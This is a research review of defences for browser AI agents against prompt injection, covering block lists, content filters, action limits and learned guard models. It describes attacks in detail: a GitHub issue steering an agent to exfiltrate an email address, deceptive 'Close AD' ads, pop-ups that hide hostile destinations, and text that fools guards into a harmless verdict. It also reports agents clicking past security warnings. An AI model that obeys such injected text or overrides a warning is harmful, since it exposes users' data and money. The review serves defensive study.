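Google Safe Browsing is probably the most widely used list of dangerous addresses, since Chrome, Safari and Firefox all rely on it. To avoid giving Google a person's full browsing history, Chrome converts each address they visit into a hash, a 32-byte code that is practically unique to that address, and uses only the first four bytes.

In the older version, which Google (2022) describes, Chrome kept a list of these fragments on the user's device and updated it about every half an hour. That became too slow. Google (2024) reports that most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes, so many came and went between two updates. Chrome therefore now uses a list on Google's server:

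1. Chrome looks in a store on the device for addresses it already knows to be safe.
2. If the address isn't there, Chrome computes the hash, encrypts the first four bytes and sends them to a server run by another company, Fastly.
3. Fastly removes the user's IP address and forwards the fragment to Google.
4. Google's server returns the full hashes of any listed addresses that begin with the same four bytes.
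5. Chrome shows a warning if one of them matches the full hash of the page.

Google doesn't learn who sent the request, and Fastly can't read the fragment. According to 9to5Google, the change was expected to block 25% more phishing attempts. Google also planned to let pages load during the check, which for an agent has the same drawback as checking rare filter rules late.

### How much the lists miss

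In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurement of coverage. They ran an AI scam investigator on newly registered websites for four weeks in October 2026 and confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand. They tested each site against four protection tools as soon as they found it and kept testing for seven days.

| Tool | All scam sites at first | All scam sites after seven days | Credential phishing at first | Other scams at first |
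| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 7.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 9.7% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% | 49.9% | 11.2% |

Even together, the four tools caught only 27.5% of the sites at first. They did much better on credential phishing, which tries to steal passwords, than on scams such as fake shops and fake job offers. This is a problem for people who use agents to shop, because a fake shop scam succeeds once the agent pays.

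The seven-day figures are probably higher than normal, because Kaur and colleagues reported every site to all four companies immediately. The first figures may slightly understate the protection, since few people had had a chance to visit the sites by then. But the researchers had also switched on Chrome's Enhanced protection, which adds machine-learning checks, so Google's list alone might have done worse.

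Criminals cause some of the delay by hiding their pages from the companies that compile the lists. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) examined phishing kits, ready-made packages for building phishing sites, and found lists of blocked IP addresses in 600 of them. Many of these lists included Google and Microsoft addresses, so those companies' crawlers would never see the phishing page.

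Lists also differ widely in what they contain and how soon they add it. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared several phishing lists with that of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. One of these, Phishing.Database, added the same domains a median of 64.4 days after the Working Group did.

*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compares three well-known threat lists on real traffic. A protective DNS service refuses to look up the numerical address of any domain on such a list. The researchers recorded a week of lookups on a network that serves hundreds of research and educational institutions, and counted 1.79 million different domain names. Of these, 3,140 were on at least one of the three lists, but only 30 were on two and none was on all three.

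The study can't show which list was right because it had no independent record of which domains were dangerous. The lists also have somewhat different aims, and some of their disagreement may come from false positives. One list's curator kept blocking a popular domain that another curator deliberately left unblocked. An agent builder could combine the lists to increase coverage, but the combined list would also contain each list's mistakes.

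Many of the agents tested in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) didn't use even the standard list. The study had eight agents open a harmless test page that Google keeps on the list, and six showed no warning, including ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet. The other two, both Anthropic products, got the warning from the browser they ran in. Developers can easily add this check, and some may have done so since.

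A warning meant for people may also be too weak for an agent. Another of the eight, Browser Use, clicked through a browser warning about an untrustworthy security certificate to finish its task. A browser should therefore refuse to open a listed address for an agent, with no button to continue.

### Trusted sites and pages shown only to agents

Even a complete list of dangerous sites would miss an injection in a comment on a trusted site. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe an attack on OpenAI's Operator agent through GitHub, a site where developers share code. The user asked the agent to investigate an issue, a report that anyone can post on a public project. The issue contained instructions to find the user's private email address on Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was signed in, and send it to the attacker's domain.

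Blocking GitHub would have stopped the attack, but it would also have prevented the agent from doing its task. A list could block that issue's address, but only after somebody had reported it, and the attacker could post another issue within a minute. The survey by Khodayari and colleagues suggests that such cases are common enough to matter.

A hostile site can also stay off a list by showing agents a different page from the one other visitors see, a form of cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes this attack. The server recognises an agent, for instance by the name its software sends with each request, and returns a page with injected instructions. Everyone else, including a list editor checking a report, gets a clean page.

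In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often popular sites treat agents differently. They requested pages from 4,705 sites under an ordinary browser's name and under 15 other names, changing nothing else. They also loaded each page three times as a browser to see how much the page varied on its own.

When the request used the name ChatGPT-User, 21% of the sites refused it and about 5% sent an altered page. Most alterations had little to do with AI, since 2.9% of sites also altered the page for an unknown bot. The researchers reviewed the differences by hand and found only four sites that sent AI systems text they never sent to browsers. Three did this in technical documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, showed a bank's sponsored text to AI agents but not to people or Google's search crawler.

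Agent-only pages therefore exist, but they are very rare on popular sites, and none of the four found was an outright attack. The study is weaker evidence about hostile sites, which are seldom popular. It also sent nearly all its requests from ordinary addresses, so it would have missed most servers that check for an AI company's real network addresses.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an AI service should also fetch the page as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. This is better than an address list because it works on the first visit to an unknown site. However, a simple comparison flagged 7.2% of sites by chance, and the researchers needed extra page loads to reduce this below 1%. The method would also be awkward behind a login, where loading a page twice may have side effects.

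### Removing content before the agent reads it

Rules that act on content don't depend on a site's reputation. One example is agent-browser-shield, a free extension from the software company PixieBrix that edits pages before an agent reads them. Its Chrome Web Store listing, *Agent Browser Shield*, describes it as an alpha release and as "source available", meaning people can read the code but may not have all the rights of an open-source licence.

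*Agent-browser-shield* (tschiller, 2026) describes an agent that put a brand its user disliked in the shopping cart because the site said the item was almost sold out. The developers first tried adding warnings to the agent's prompt. When that didn't work, they decided to remove such material before the agent could read it.

PixieBrix's *Rules reference* lists 28 rules, of which 26 are on by default. Twelve are meant to stop prompt injection. Eight of these could be called channel rules, because each closes off a place where text can hide or where strangers can write, regardless of the text's content. The other four are wording rules, which remove text only if it matches known phrases.

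| Rule | Type | What it removes | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden text | Channel | Text that is transparent, off-screen or the same colour as its background | Text marked for screen readers, and blocks styled not to display |
| Invisible characters | Channel | Most characters that have no visible shape | A few that emoji, Persian and Hindi need |
| HTML comments | Channel | Nearly all comments in the page's code | Comments inside scripts and style sheets |
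| Reviews | Channel | Review text on supported sites | Average star ratings |
| Known injections | Wording | Sections that match a set of patterns | Anything in new wording |
| Image descriptions and similar labels | Wording | Labels that match the same patterns | All other labels |

On Saxton's page about bins, the extension would remove the instruction in the HTML comment and the white text on a white background. It would leave the block styled not to display, because sites use the same style for collapsed menus. It would also leave the image description and the visible note, unless their wording matched a pattern. It might or might not remove the one-pixel element, because it keeps some tiny elements that sites provide for screen readers.

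These exceptions are the main weakness of channel rules. For example, the extension keeps text in elements labelled "sr-only", a common label for screen-reader text, partly because Amazon's search results put prices in such text. An attacker can give an injection the same label. For years, advertisers exploited a similar weakness in EasyList's exception rules.

Wording rules are even easier to evade. All four use the same patterns, so a phrase that gets past one will get past the others. The documentation omits the patterns, but an attacker can install the extension and test phrases until one gets through. None of the 28 rules is meant to replace lookalike letters, such as those in the advert for "military glasses", with ordinary ones.

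Chen and colleagues also searched for text aimed at AI systems using a set of typical phrases. The search missed three of the four sites with agent-only text, and they found those three only by reading the pages.

### Which rules last longer

Some rules based on wording last a long time, as EasyList's old rule against folders named "ads" did. A list of common phrases could catch many copied pranks for years, but serious attackers have more reason to change their wording.

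Rules that block a channel, such as hidden text, should stay useful longer than rules that match particular wording, because an attacker can't get around them by rephrasing. An attacker who can't hide text has to put it where people can see it, and somebody may report it. Rules against hidden text are relevant to most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, though the rules don't yet cover every hiding place.

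A channel rule can still go out of date when sites begin to use the channel for something helpful. Chen and colleagues found that 17% of the popular domains they could load publish a file called llms.txt, which helps AI systems find their way around a site. On about 70 sites, the file also contains instructions for models on how to describe the company, which of its pages to prefer or which of its products to recommend. A rule that removed the whole file would remove both the guide and the promotion.

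The same distinction applies to the extension's rules against manipulative design. One relabels buttons such as "No, I'd rather pay full price" as "No thanks" and leaves them working. It depends on wording, so a shop can defeat it with a new phrase. Another clears every pre-ticked box on a checkout page, whatever the label says. It will probably work for longer, but the agent then has to tick any box it needs. A third tests behaviour, hiding a countdown timer only if its number falls during a 1.5-second check.

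### What the agent loses

Hiding a whole type of page content removes useful material along with the harmful. Without reviews, an agent can see that a kettle has three stars but not that its lid breaks. The extension also masks phone numbers by default, which would stop an agent from finding a restaurant's number. It hides page footers, which would have removed the phishing site's claim to be India's official betting site, but footers often link to a shop's returns policy. It also hides notices that only three seats are left, which may be true.

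Users can turn off individual rules, but cases where the task requires the risky material are harder. An agent asked to summarise reviews has to read them, and one asked to investigate a GitHub issue has to read the issue. A channel rule does not help when the injection is in the material the user asked about.

The company's published benchmark measures task success and token use, not protection. In *I made an AI agent scrape 19 real websites*, Joiner ran 19 ordinary tasks three times each with the extension and three times without it. On one cluttered page, the agent used 71% fewer tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) with the extension. An agent looking for Target's top air fryer succeeded in all three runs with the extension and in one of three without it. On a couple of pages that were already clean, the agent used more tokens with the extension.

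This suggests the rules don't ruin ordinary browsing, but none of the tasks involved an attack and three runs are very few. A useful test would put injections in each channel, let an attacker revise them, and count how many tasks fail because the extension removed something necessary.

### Does ordinary ad blocking protect an agent?

Agent-browser-shield includes an ad blocker that deletes ads from several large networks and hides others with about 13,000 cosmetic rules from EasyList. Cosmetic rules leave the hidden ads in the HTML, so an agent that reads the HTML could still see them.

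Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *AdInject* that ads are a serious risk for agents. They assumed an attacker who can buy an ad but can't run code on the page, see inside the agent or know its task. Their ad, titled "CRITICAL NOTIFICATION", claimed that an advertisement was blocking the content the agent needed, and offered a "Close AD" button that opened the attacker's page.

They tested the ad on 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites. Agents using GPT-4o clicked it in 73% to 94% of runs, depending on how they read the page, and agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 38% to 67%. An ordinary coffee ad got no clicks. The agents completed their tasks about as often as before, so a user might not notice that anything had happened.

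The attack was stronger when the researchers had a language model guess visitors' likely tasks from each site's home page and rewrite the ad to suit them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet working only from the accessibility tree, this raised the click rate from 38% to 64%.

These rates may overstate the danger today. Wang and colleagues counted clicks, not stolen data or money. They inserted the ads with their own test server, whereas a real ad network might have rejected them. The models they tested are old, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

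The experiment is also good evidence against relying on rules that filter by wording. A version of the ad with an emphatic instruction to disregard all previous instructions got no clicks from either model. A phrase filter would probably have caught that version and missed the polite one that worked.

Warning the agent did little unless the warning described the trick. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to interact with ads, it still clicked in about 93% of runs. A warning that named the "Close AD" button reduced this to 57% when placed next to the user's task, but only to 89% when placed in the agent's general instructions. An attacker could also get around such a warning by renaming the button.

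Wang and colleagues didn't test an ad blocker. One would probably have done much better against ads from known servers, because a network rule would block such an ad whatever its wording. In effect, EasyList's volunteers already maintain a large set of channel rules that agent builders can use for free. Yet of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues tested, only Comet had a built-in ad blocker, which uses code from Brave.

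Agent builders have little reason to leave out this protection, but it has the same gaps for agents as for human readers, and it does nothing about comments or hostile sites.

### Limiting what the agent can do

An action limit can prevent harm even after an injection has fooled the agent, but it is hard to describe the forbidden action in a way that a browser can check. A click at a given point on the screen might open an email or delete it, so a rule about clicks would be of little use. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

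CELLMATE is a Chrome extension that checks the requests the browser sends to websites. An agent can reach Amazon's order button in many ways, but placing the order always sends the same kind of request. A file called an agent sitemap gives each important request on a site a name, such as "PlaceOrder". A set of policies then allows each named request, refuses it, or allows it under a condition.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for no more than $50. CELLMATE would handle the task as follows:

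1. A language model reads the user's request and works out that the agent needs only Amazon.
2. It selects the smallest set of policies that will do, including one that allows orders up to a maximum, and sets that maximum to $50.
3. The user checks the policies and approves them.
4. While the agent works, the extension refuses any request that the policies don't allow, including requests to unrelated sites.
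5. When the agent tries to place the order, the extension compares the total on the checkout page with $50.

The model selects the policies before the agent opens any page, so an injection can't make it grant more access. A hijacked agent could still place two orders for $49 each, so a policy can also limit the number of orders.

With suitable policies, the attack through the GitHub issue would fail, because the task doesn't require Hacker News or the attacker's domain. The extension would also refuse the request when an agent clicked the false "Close AD" button. It wouldn't have to recognise either attack. Google's coarser limit in Chrome controls which sites an agent may read or act on.

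### How well CELLMATE works

Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE on GitLab, another site for sharing code, with two tasks that involved commenting on an issue or upvoting it. They assumed that the attacker already had full control of the agent, so they wrote 12 scripts that directly tried to achieve an attacker's goals, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token. CELLMATE blocked all 12.

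This is strong evidence that the enforcement works however clever the injection is, but it doesn't mean that CELLMATE would stop every attack. All 12 goals required an action that the policies forbade. The researchers left out the benchmark's attacks on Reddit because these mostly used permitted actions, such as posting a comment, to publish harmful content. Similarly, a hijacked agent allowed to comment on a GitLab issue could paste private information into the comment. CELLMATE also doesn't check messages sent over WebSockets, a type of connection that some ad networks once used to avoid blockers.

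The extension added little delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without it, 14.9 seconds with it and a sitemap of 100 entries, and 16.0 seconds with 300 entries. An agent usually spends much longer waiting for its model.

Choosing the policies is less reliable than enforcing them. The researchers tested three leading models on 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks. The models chose exactly the right policies in at least 94% of cases in each category. On 32 shopping tasks that also needed details such as a price limit, they got everything right in 81% to 97% of cases. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. Others left out a necessary permission, which would make the task fail, or added an unnecessary one, which would let an attacker do more. A user who reads the approval screen carefully could catch these mistakes.

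### Who would write the rules for each site?

Meng and colleagues expect each site's developers, who know what every request does, to write its sitemap and policies. They also suggest company administrators or volunteer projects like EasyList as alternatives. Writing a sitemap takes considerable work. The researchers wrote 51 entries for GitLab by hand, while GitLab documents about 190 functions that other programs can use. If a sitemap leaves out an important action, CELLMATE may not make the user any safer. Somebody also has to update the sitemap whenever the site changes its requests.

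These rules have a large advantage over a filter list because the site is usually on the user's side. Publishers changed their addresses to get round EasyList, but Amazon does not want hijacked agents placing orders. It could keep its requests stable, or at least publish a new sitemap with each change.

Whether enough sites would bother is much less certain. Many currently prefer to keep agents out, and 21% refused ChatGPT-User. The spread of llms.txt suggests that some are willing to write files for agents, but that file takes less work and can promote the site's products. A few large shops, banks and email services are probably the most realistic place to start, because they have their own security staff and handle many of the actions that could hurt a user most.

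## How well do learned detectors protect an AI agent?

A learned detector can check any page an agent opens, whereas somebody has to write an action limit for each site. The best detectors now catch nearly every injection in tests with a fixed set of attacks. They do much worse against pop-ups that look ordinary and against attackers who revise an attack until it gets through. They also raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because so few pages are hostile.

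### What a guard model reads, and when it can stop the agent

Guard models differ in what they read. BrowseSafe, by Zhang and colleagues, reads only the HTML, so it cannot see an instruction inside an image. WebSentinel, by Wang and colleagues, also works from the HTML. The guards in *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) and *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) read the page's text, a screenshot and the user's task. The task is useful because a request for a home address is normal when the user is ordering a kettle but suspicious when the user only wants a news summary.

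WebAgentGuard and WARD run at the same time as the agent. With WebAgentGuard, the agent chooses its next action while the guard classifies the page, and the system holds the action until the guard approves it. If the guard flags the page, the system asks the user and ends the task if the user refuses. Holding the action avoids the danger of late checks described earlier for ad blockers.

Running the guard in parallel with the agent adds no delay as long as the guard finishes first. Cao and colleagues found that agents took between 3.6 and 12 seconds per step and the guard, WARD, took about 2.4. An agent that took less time per step than WARD would have to wait for it.

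BrowseSafe checks any tool output that could contain a stranger's text, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. It splits a long page into pieces, checks them in parallel, and blocks the whole page if any piece looks hostile. The agent then receives a short notice that the system blocked something. The notice doesn't repeat the hostile text, because the agent might obey it. Splitting keeps the check fast, but an attack spread over two pieces could get through.

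WebSentinel resembles Topciu's method, in which a rule selects part of a page and a model judges it. It uses code patterns to find the places where attacks tend to appear, such as forms, comments and emails. It uses the language model GPT-4o to find pop-ups, whose code varies too much for a fixed pattern. WebSentinel then compares each part with the rest of the page and checks, for example, whether a form asks for details that another form already collects.

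WebSentinel relies heavily on its selection step. Without it, the share of attacks missed in one set rose from 1.2% to 62.3%, and false positives on a set of clean pages rose from 1.3% to 39.5%. But several of the patterns match labels in the code of Reddit and GitLab, so somebody would have to update them when those sites change, as editors do with cosmetic rules.

### Four guard models compared

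The table shows the main published results. VPI-Bench is a collection of pop-ups, emails and messages that contain explicit instructions for agents.

| Guard model | Training data | Coverage | False positives | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe | 11,039 pages based on real websites, half with invented injections | 84.1% | Threshold set for 1% of pages | Under 1 second |
| WebSentinel | None (it gives GPT-4o detailed instructions) | 98.8% to 100%, depending on the attack | 0.3% to 1.4% of pages | Not reported in seconds |
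| WebAgentGuard | 5,375 synthetic pages | 86% to 88% on VPI-Bench | 5% to 14% of steps in WARD's tests | 2.2 to 3.2 seconds in its own tests, 9 to 10 in WARD's |
| WARD | About 177,000 samples, plus attacks aimed at the guard itself | 99.6% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.35% of steps | 2.2 to 2.5 seconds |

The rows come from different tests, most of them run by the guard's own developers, so WARD's apparent clear lead, with WebSentinel close behind, may not hold in a direct comparison. BrowseSafe's developers aimed for 1% false positives, but their other scores imply a rate just under 2%. WebSentinel's selection step looks for the kinds of page element that the five attacks in its tests use, so the results may not hold for a new kind of attack.

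Independent tests don't settle the question either, because their results conflict. Wang and colleagues found that BrowseSafe caught 25.7% of the attacks in EIA, a set that uses fake form fields to collect personal details, and 89.6% of those in VPI-Bench. Cao and colleagues found that it caught 94.8% of the EIA attacks and none of the VPI-Bench attacks.

Some of the VPI-Bench attacks in the second test appeared only in the screenshot, which BrowseSafe doesn't read. That may explain part of the gap on VPI-Bench, but it can't explain the gap on EIA. The two teams probably also prepared the HTML differently. An agent builder should therefore test a guard on pages in the exact format the agent reads, because a score published for another format may be badly wrong for that one.

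BrowseSafe also tested its detector on material missing from its training data. The detector's normal F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.905. It rose to 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, but fell to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and 0.788 on attacks in unfamiliar parts of the page. Channel rules have a similar weakness, since they cover only the hiding places their writers thought of.

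The strengths of the two defences also overlap. Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 detectors, which on average did best on attacks in places people can't see, such as HTML comments, and worse on attacks in the visible text. Their average accuracy was 84.9% for blunt commands and 74.6% for attacks worded to resemble ordinary content. The attacks that detectors handle best are therefore largely the ones a rule against hidden text would remove anyway, so using both defences should help less than their separate scores suggest.

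### Harmless text that looks like an instruction

Ordinary web pages contain many instructions, such as "sign in to continue", and many have hidden text for good reasons. Zhang and colleagues added harmless elements of this kind to their test pages. The detectors' average accuracy, counting hostile and harmless pages equally, fell from 90.2% with no added elements to 81.2% with three. Adding more made little difference.

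These are averages over all the detectors, so BrowseSafe's own loss may have been smaller. Its developers had trained it on harmless lookalikes because earlier versions memorised words that are common in attacks.

The best evidence on this problem comes from BrowseSafe++, a larger collection that Chen, Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026. It has 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection, so a detector can't score well by recognising the topic or layout. Most of the injections (32,187) came from live pages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026.

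Among the general models that worked from instructions alone, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, but it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages, depending on the page format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% to 5%, but its other scores imply that it missed more than a fifth of the attacks, compared with about 4% for GPT-6 Astra.

The researchers also trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on the pairs. It learned to classify each page separately and to score the attacked page in each pair higher than its clean copy. It wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML, 5.8% as accessibility trees and 7.4% in Markdown, a simplified text format, and it caught more than 90% of the attacks in all three. It had an advantage over the general models because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. But it has only 0.8 billion parameters, which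 makes it far cheaper to run, and training a small model on matched pairs looks like a better use of money than using a large one to check every page.

Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while doing a task. This is a good reason to use a separate guard, even one built on the same model as the agent.

### How many of the alarms are real

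Suppose an agent's users open one million pages, of which 100 are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of hostile pages flags 90 of these and misses 10. If it has a 1% false-positive rate, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless pages, so fewer than 1% of the pages it flags are hostile.

Even a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.25%, close to WARD's, would raise about 2,500 false alarms on a million pages containing 100 injections. For half of its alarms to be real, a detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless page in 11,000, and none of the four guards is close to that. The large crawl by Khodayari and colleagues also found far fewer injections than the 100 per million pages assumed here.

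The live data behind BrowseSafe++ suggest that false alarms are common in practice. Over about a year, the agent's own classifier flagged roughly 603,000 pages. The researchers added pages that contained suspicious phrases, removed duplicates, and had three language models vote on the remaining 1.09 million. The models judged that 58,036 of these pages (5.3%) contained an injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all 58,036, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct. The developers may have set the classifier to flag anything doubtful and let a later check decide, which would be reasonable if the later check is good.

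The harm from a false alarm depends on how easily the agent can recover. An agent comparing prices, for example, can often skip one shop and try another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a false-positive rate of 5% or even 10% could be acceptable in systems that recover easily, if it means catching more attacks.

Asking the user is more disruptive. Agents took about nine steps per task in Cao and colleagues' harmless tasks, and the larger version of WebAgentGuard wrongly flagged 12% to 14% of the steps, which is more than one false alarm per task. People who see that many warnings will probably start approving the flagged steps without reading the warnings. WARD would interrupt about one task in 40, which seems tolerable.

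### Attacks that contain no instruction

Most detectors look for an instruction, and some attacks don't contain one. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detectors on six known attacks, using both text and images. Of the 991 hostile pieces of text, 390 had no explicit instruction. Some detectors did fairly well or very well on explicit instructions and visible changes to images, but they largely failed on text without an explicit instruction and on image changes too small for people to see. Combining several detectors caught more attacks but produced a few more false positives.

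Attackers don't always need explicit instructions, as the polite "Close AD" advert showed. WebSentinel partly solves this problem by checking whether each part of a page makes sense in context. It caught 98.8% of the EIA attacks, many of which contain no explicit instruction. It can also use HTML patterns to find the code that alters a page's pixels, which is easier than spotting the altered pixels in a screenshot. However, an attacker could use a kind of page element that WebSentinel doesn't extract.

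Cao and colleagues describe an attack that WARD failed to detect on Kleinanzeigen, a German site for classified ads. The user wanted a list of ten used city bikes in Berlin for under €200. The attack added a box labelled "Smart Search" with ten invented listings, already in the format the user had asked for. The researchers point out that many real sites have boxes like this, so a stricter guard would raise more false alarms. The box contained false information that fitted the task rather than an order to the agent, and this kind of attack looked hardest to stop from the start.

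### Attackers who know the defence

A fixed test shows how a defence handles attacks that weren't designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). Using several kinds of automated search and human guidance, they got past all 12, although such defences had looked robust against fixed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about visual ad blockers seven years earlier.

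Attackers can adapt by targeting the guard, which reads the same page as the agent. Chen and colleagues, who developed WebAgentGuard, tested it by adding a blunt command to return a harmless verdict. Its coverage on VPI-Bench rose to 100%, probably because the command so obviously signalled an attack. When Cao and colleagues later put text imitating a finished verdict in the HTML, the larger WebAgentGuard's coverage on their test pages fell from 85.2% to 22.9%, so the developers' test had made the guard look much safer than it was.

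WARD had a similar weakness until its developers trained it on 10,500 attacks of this type. It then caught all of them, including ones with new wording, so training can evidently fix a specific weakness once somebody has found it.

WARD's developers also trained it against an attacker that adapts. A language model wrote attacks, kept a record of what had worked, and tried again when WARD caught one. The attacks that got through became new training examples. In a later test, the attacker had ten attempts at each of a set of unfamiliar pages. It succeeded on 3.1% to 5.6% of them, depending on WARD's size, compared with 21.9% to 28.8% before this training.

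The same program generated both the training attacks and the test attacks, which may have helped WARD. But WARD also did well against a different attack program, which used another language model and tasks such as summarising documents. That program succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD and about 92% of the time against PromptArmor, a defence that prompts a language model to look for injections.

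WebSentinel's developers, Wang and colleagues, ran a smaller test in which an automated attacker had up to 20 rounds to improve each attack. The attacker's success rate against the agent was 64% without WebSentinel and 6% with it. They explain that the attacks had to become less harmful to get past the checks, and they leave stronger adaptive attacks for future work.

On this evidence, WARD in particular seemed close to solving the problem in the spring of 2026, although all of these attackers still had to state a harmful goal on the page that the guard read.

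### Pop-ups that hide where they lead

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues removed that clue in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026). Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, uses pop-ups with ordinary requests, such as to confirm that the visitor is human, sign in again or allow notifications. The button leads somewhere hostile, but its destination appears only in the page's code, not in the screenshot.

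The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes to make 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent, or 360 in total. One kind works only from screenshots, and the other also gets a list of the buttons and fields on the page. Each agent had a harmless task, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television on Walmart's site.

A run counted as a compromise if the agent requested the attacker's file, typed something into the attacker's sign-in form or granted the attacker permission before any defence intervened. All the files and passwords were harmless stand-ins.

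In the adaptive version, a language model revised each pop-up for up to ten rounds. It had access to a description of the defence and to the defence's responses, but not to its code or internal values. It could change the wording and some of the appearance, but not the user's task or the button's destination.

The table shows the share of runs that ended in a compromise for some of the defences, and the average across all 11 the researchers tested (10 for the screenshot agent).

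| Defence | Agent with element list, fixed pages | Agent with element list, adaptive attack | Screenshot agent, fixed pages | Screenshot agent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.3% | not applicable | 92.0% | not applicable |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which analyses the screenshot | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks if an action fits the task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
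| Worked examples of how to spot an attack | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Adaptation explains only a small part of the averages of about 92%. The agents fell for about nine in ten of the fixed pages without any defence, and most of the defences made almost no difference even before the attacker adapted. Three detectors from *WAInjectBench* flagged none of the fixed pages.

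Adaptation mattered most for the few defences that had worked. SnapGuard's early success was partly luck, because nearly all of its alarms came from a check for unusually simple images, and the plain borders around one agent's screenshots triggered that check. DeAction held up best for the agent with the element list, but it also raised an alarm in 43 of that agent's 60 runs on harmless pages, so it would be very annoying to use.

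Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. The successful pages also compromised two other open models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, in 84% to 95% of runs on average. The study didn't test a frontier model, and a more capable agent might well refuse to download a file when its task is to find a television. However, the same Qwen model also revised the attacks, and a stronger model might have written better ones. The 92% is therefore good evidence about the guards but weak evidence about the best current agents.

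WARD's failure here is consistent with its better earlier results. It is very good at finding a stated harmful request, and these pop-ups don't state one. When the same researchers tested WARD on the explicit pop-ups from VPI-Bench, it stopped every compromise.

The guards may also not receive the information they need. WARD reduces the HTML to its text and tag names, and WebAgentGuard removes the tags' attributes, which include link addresses. A guard that reads a page in this form can't distinguish a real sign-in button from a fake one with the same label. A simple rule could check whether the button leads to another company's domain, although some real sign-in buttons do that too.

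### What happened when the researchers retrained WARD

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then trained the larger version of WARD on their attack pages. To check for side effects, they made harmless versions of the same pages, in which each pop-up showed a legitimate notice and did not lead to a harmful destination.

| | Screenshot agent, before | Screenshot agent, after | Agent with element list, before | Agent with element list, after |
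| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compromise on the attack pages | 91.5% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups | 1.1% | 38.9% | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms on harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups | 0% | 45.6% | 0% | 42.1% |

The retrained guard stopped every attack but also flagged many ordinary pop-ups. It seems to have learned to treat pop-ups in general as suspicious. It also raised false alarms on VPI-Bench pages unrelated to the new attacks.

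The 0% is weaker evidence of protection than it seems, because the researchers appear to have tested the new guard on the same attack pages they used to train it. They also don't report testing it against a new adaptive attack, so an attacker who knew about the retraining might get through again.

These results suggest that training speed is a poor measure of how fast a learned detector can be updated. Retraining a small model can be quick, as it was for Percival, but it can change how the model classifies any page, so developers have to test the model on a large set of harmless pages before they release it. They may then have to find more harmless examples and retrain it. A filter-list editor who blocks one address knows which pages the rule can affect, and can narrow an overly broad rule by editing a line. Developers can't make that kind of edit to a retrained guard that flags three-quarters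 of harmless pop-ups.

Retraining may work better than it did in this test. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues describe training on the attack pages and don't mention adding harmless pop-ups, whereas WARD's developers had mixed in harmless pages at every stage. Training on matched pairs of harmful and harmless pages, as in BrowseSafe-Guard, would probably have caused fewer false alarms. But this can help only if the guard's input differs between the two pages, so developers might also have to include the button's destination in that input.

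Collecting good pairs takes time as well. The live injections in BrowseSafe++ took more than a year to gather, and the researchers discarded many of them during later checks. A company with a widely used agent could collect injections continuously, since its users come across new attacks every day, but a small developer would have to depend on what others publish.

### Training the agent itself to resist

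Developers can also train the agent's own model to ignore injections. Anthropic does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding Claude when it recognises injections in simulated web pages and refuses to comply. Anthropic also runs classifiers over all untrusted content, and human testers look for new attacks.

Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, from a test in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each simulated setting. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. For the older Sonnet 4, the improved safeguards lowered the rate from 13.8% to 2.0%. Both reductions exceed 80% and are larger than the difference between the two models.

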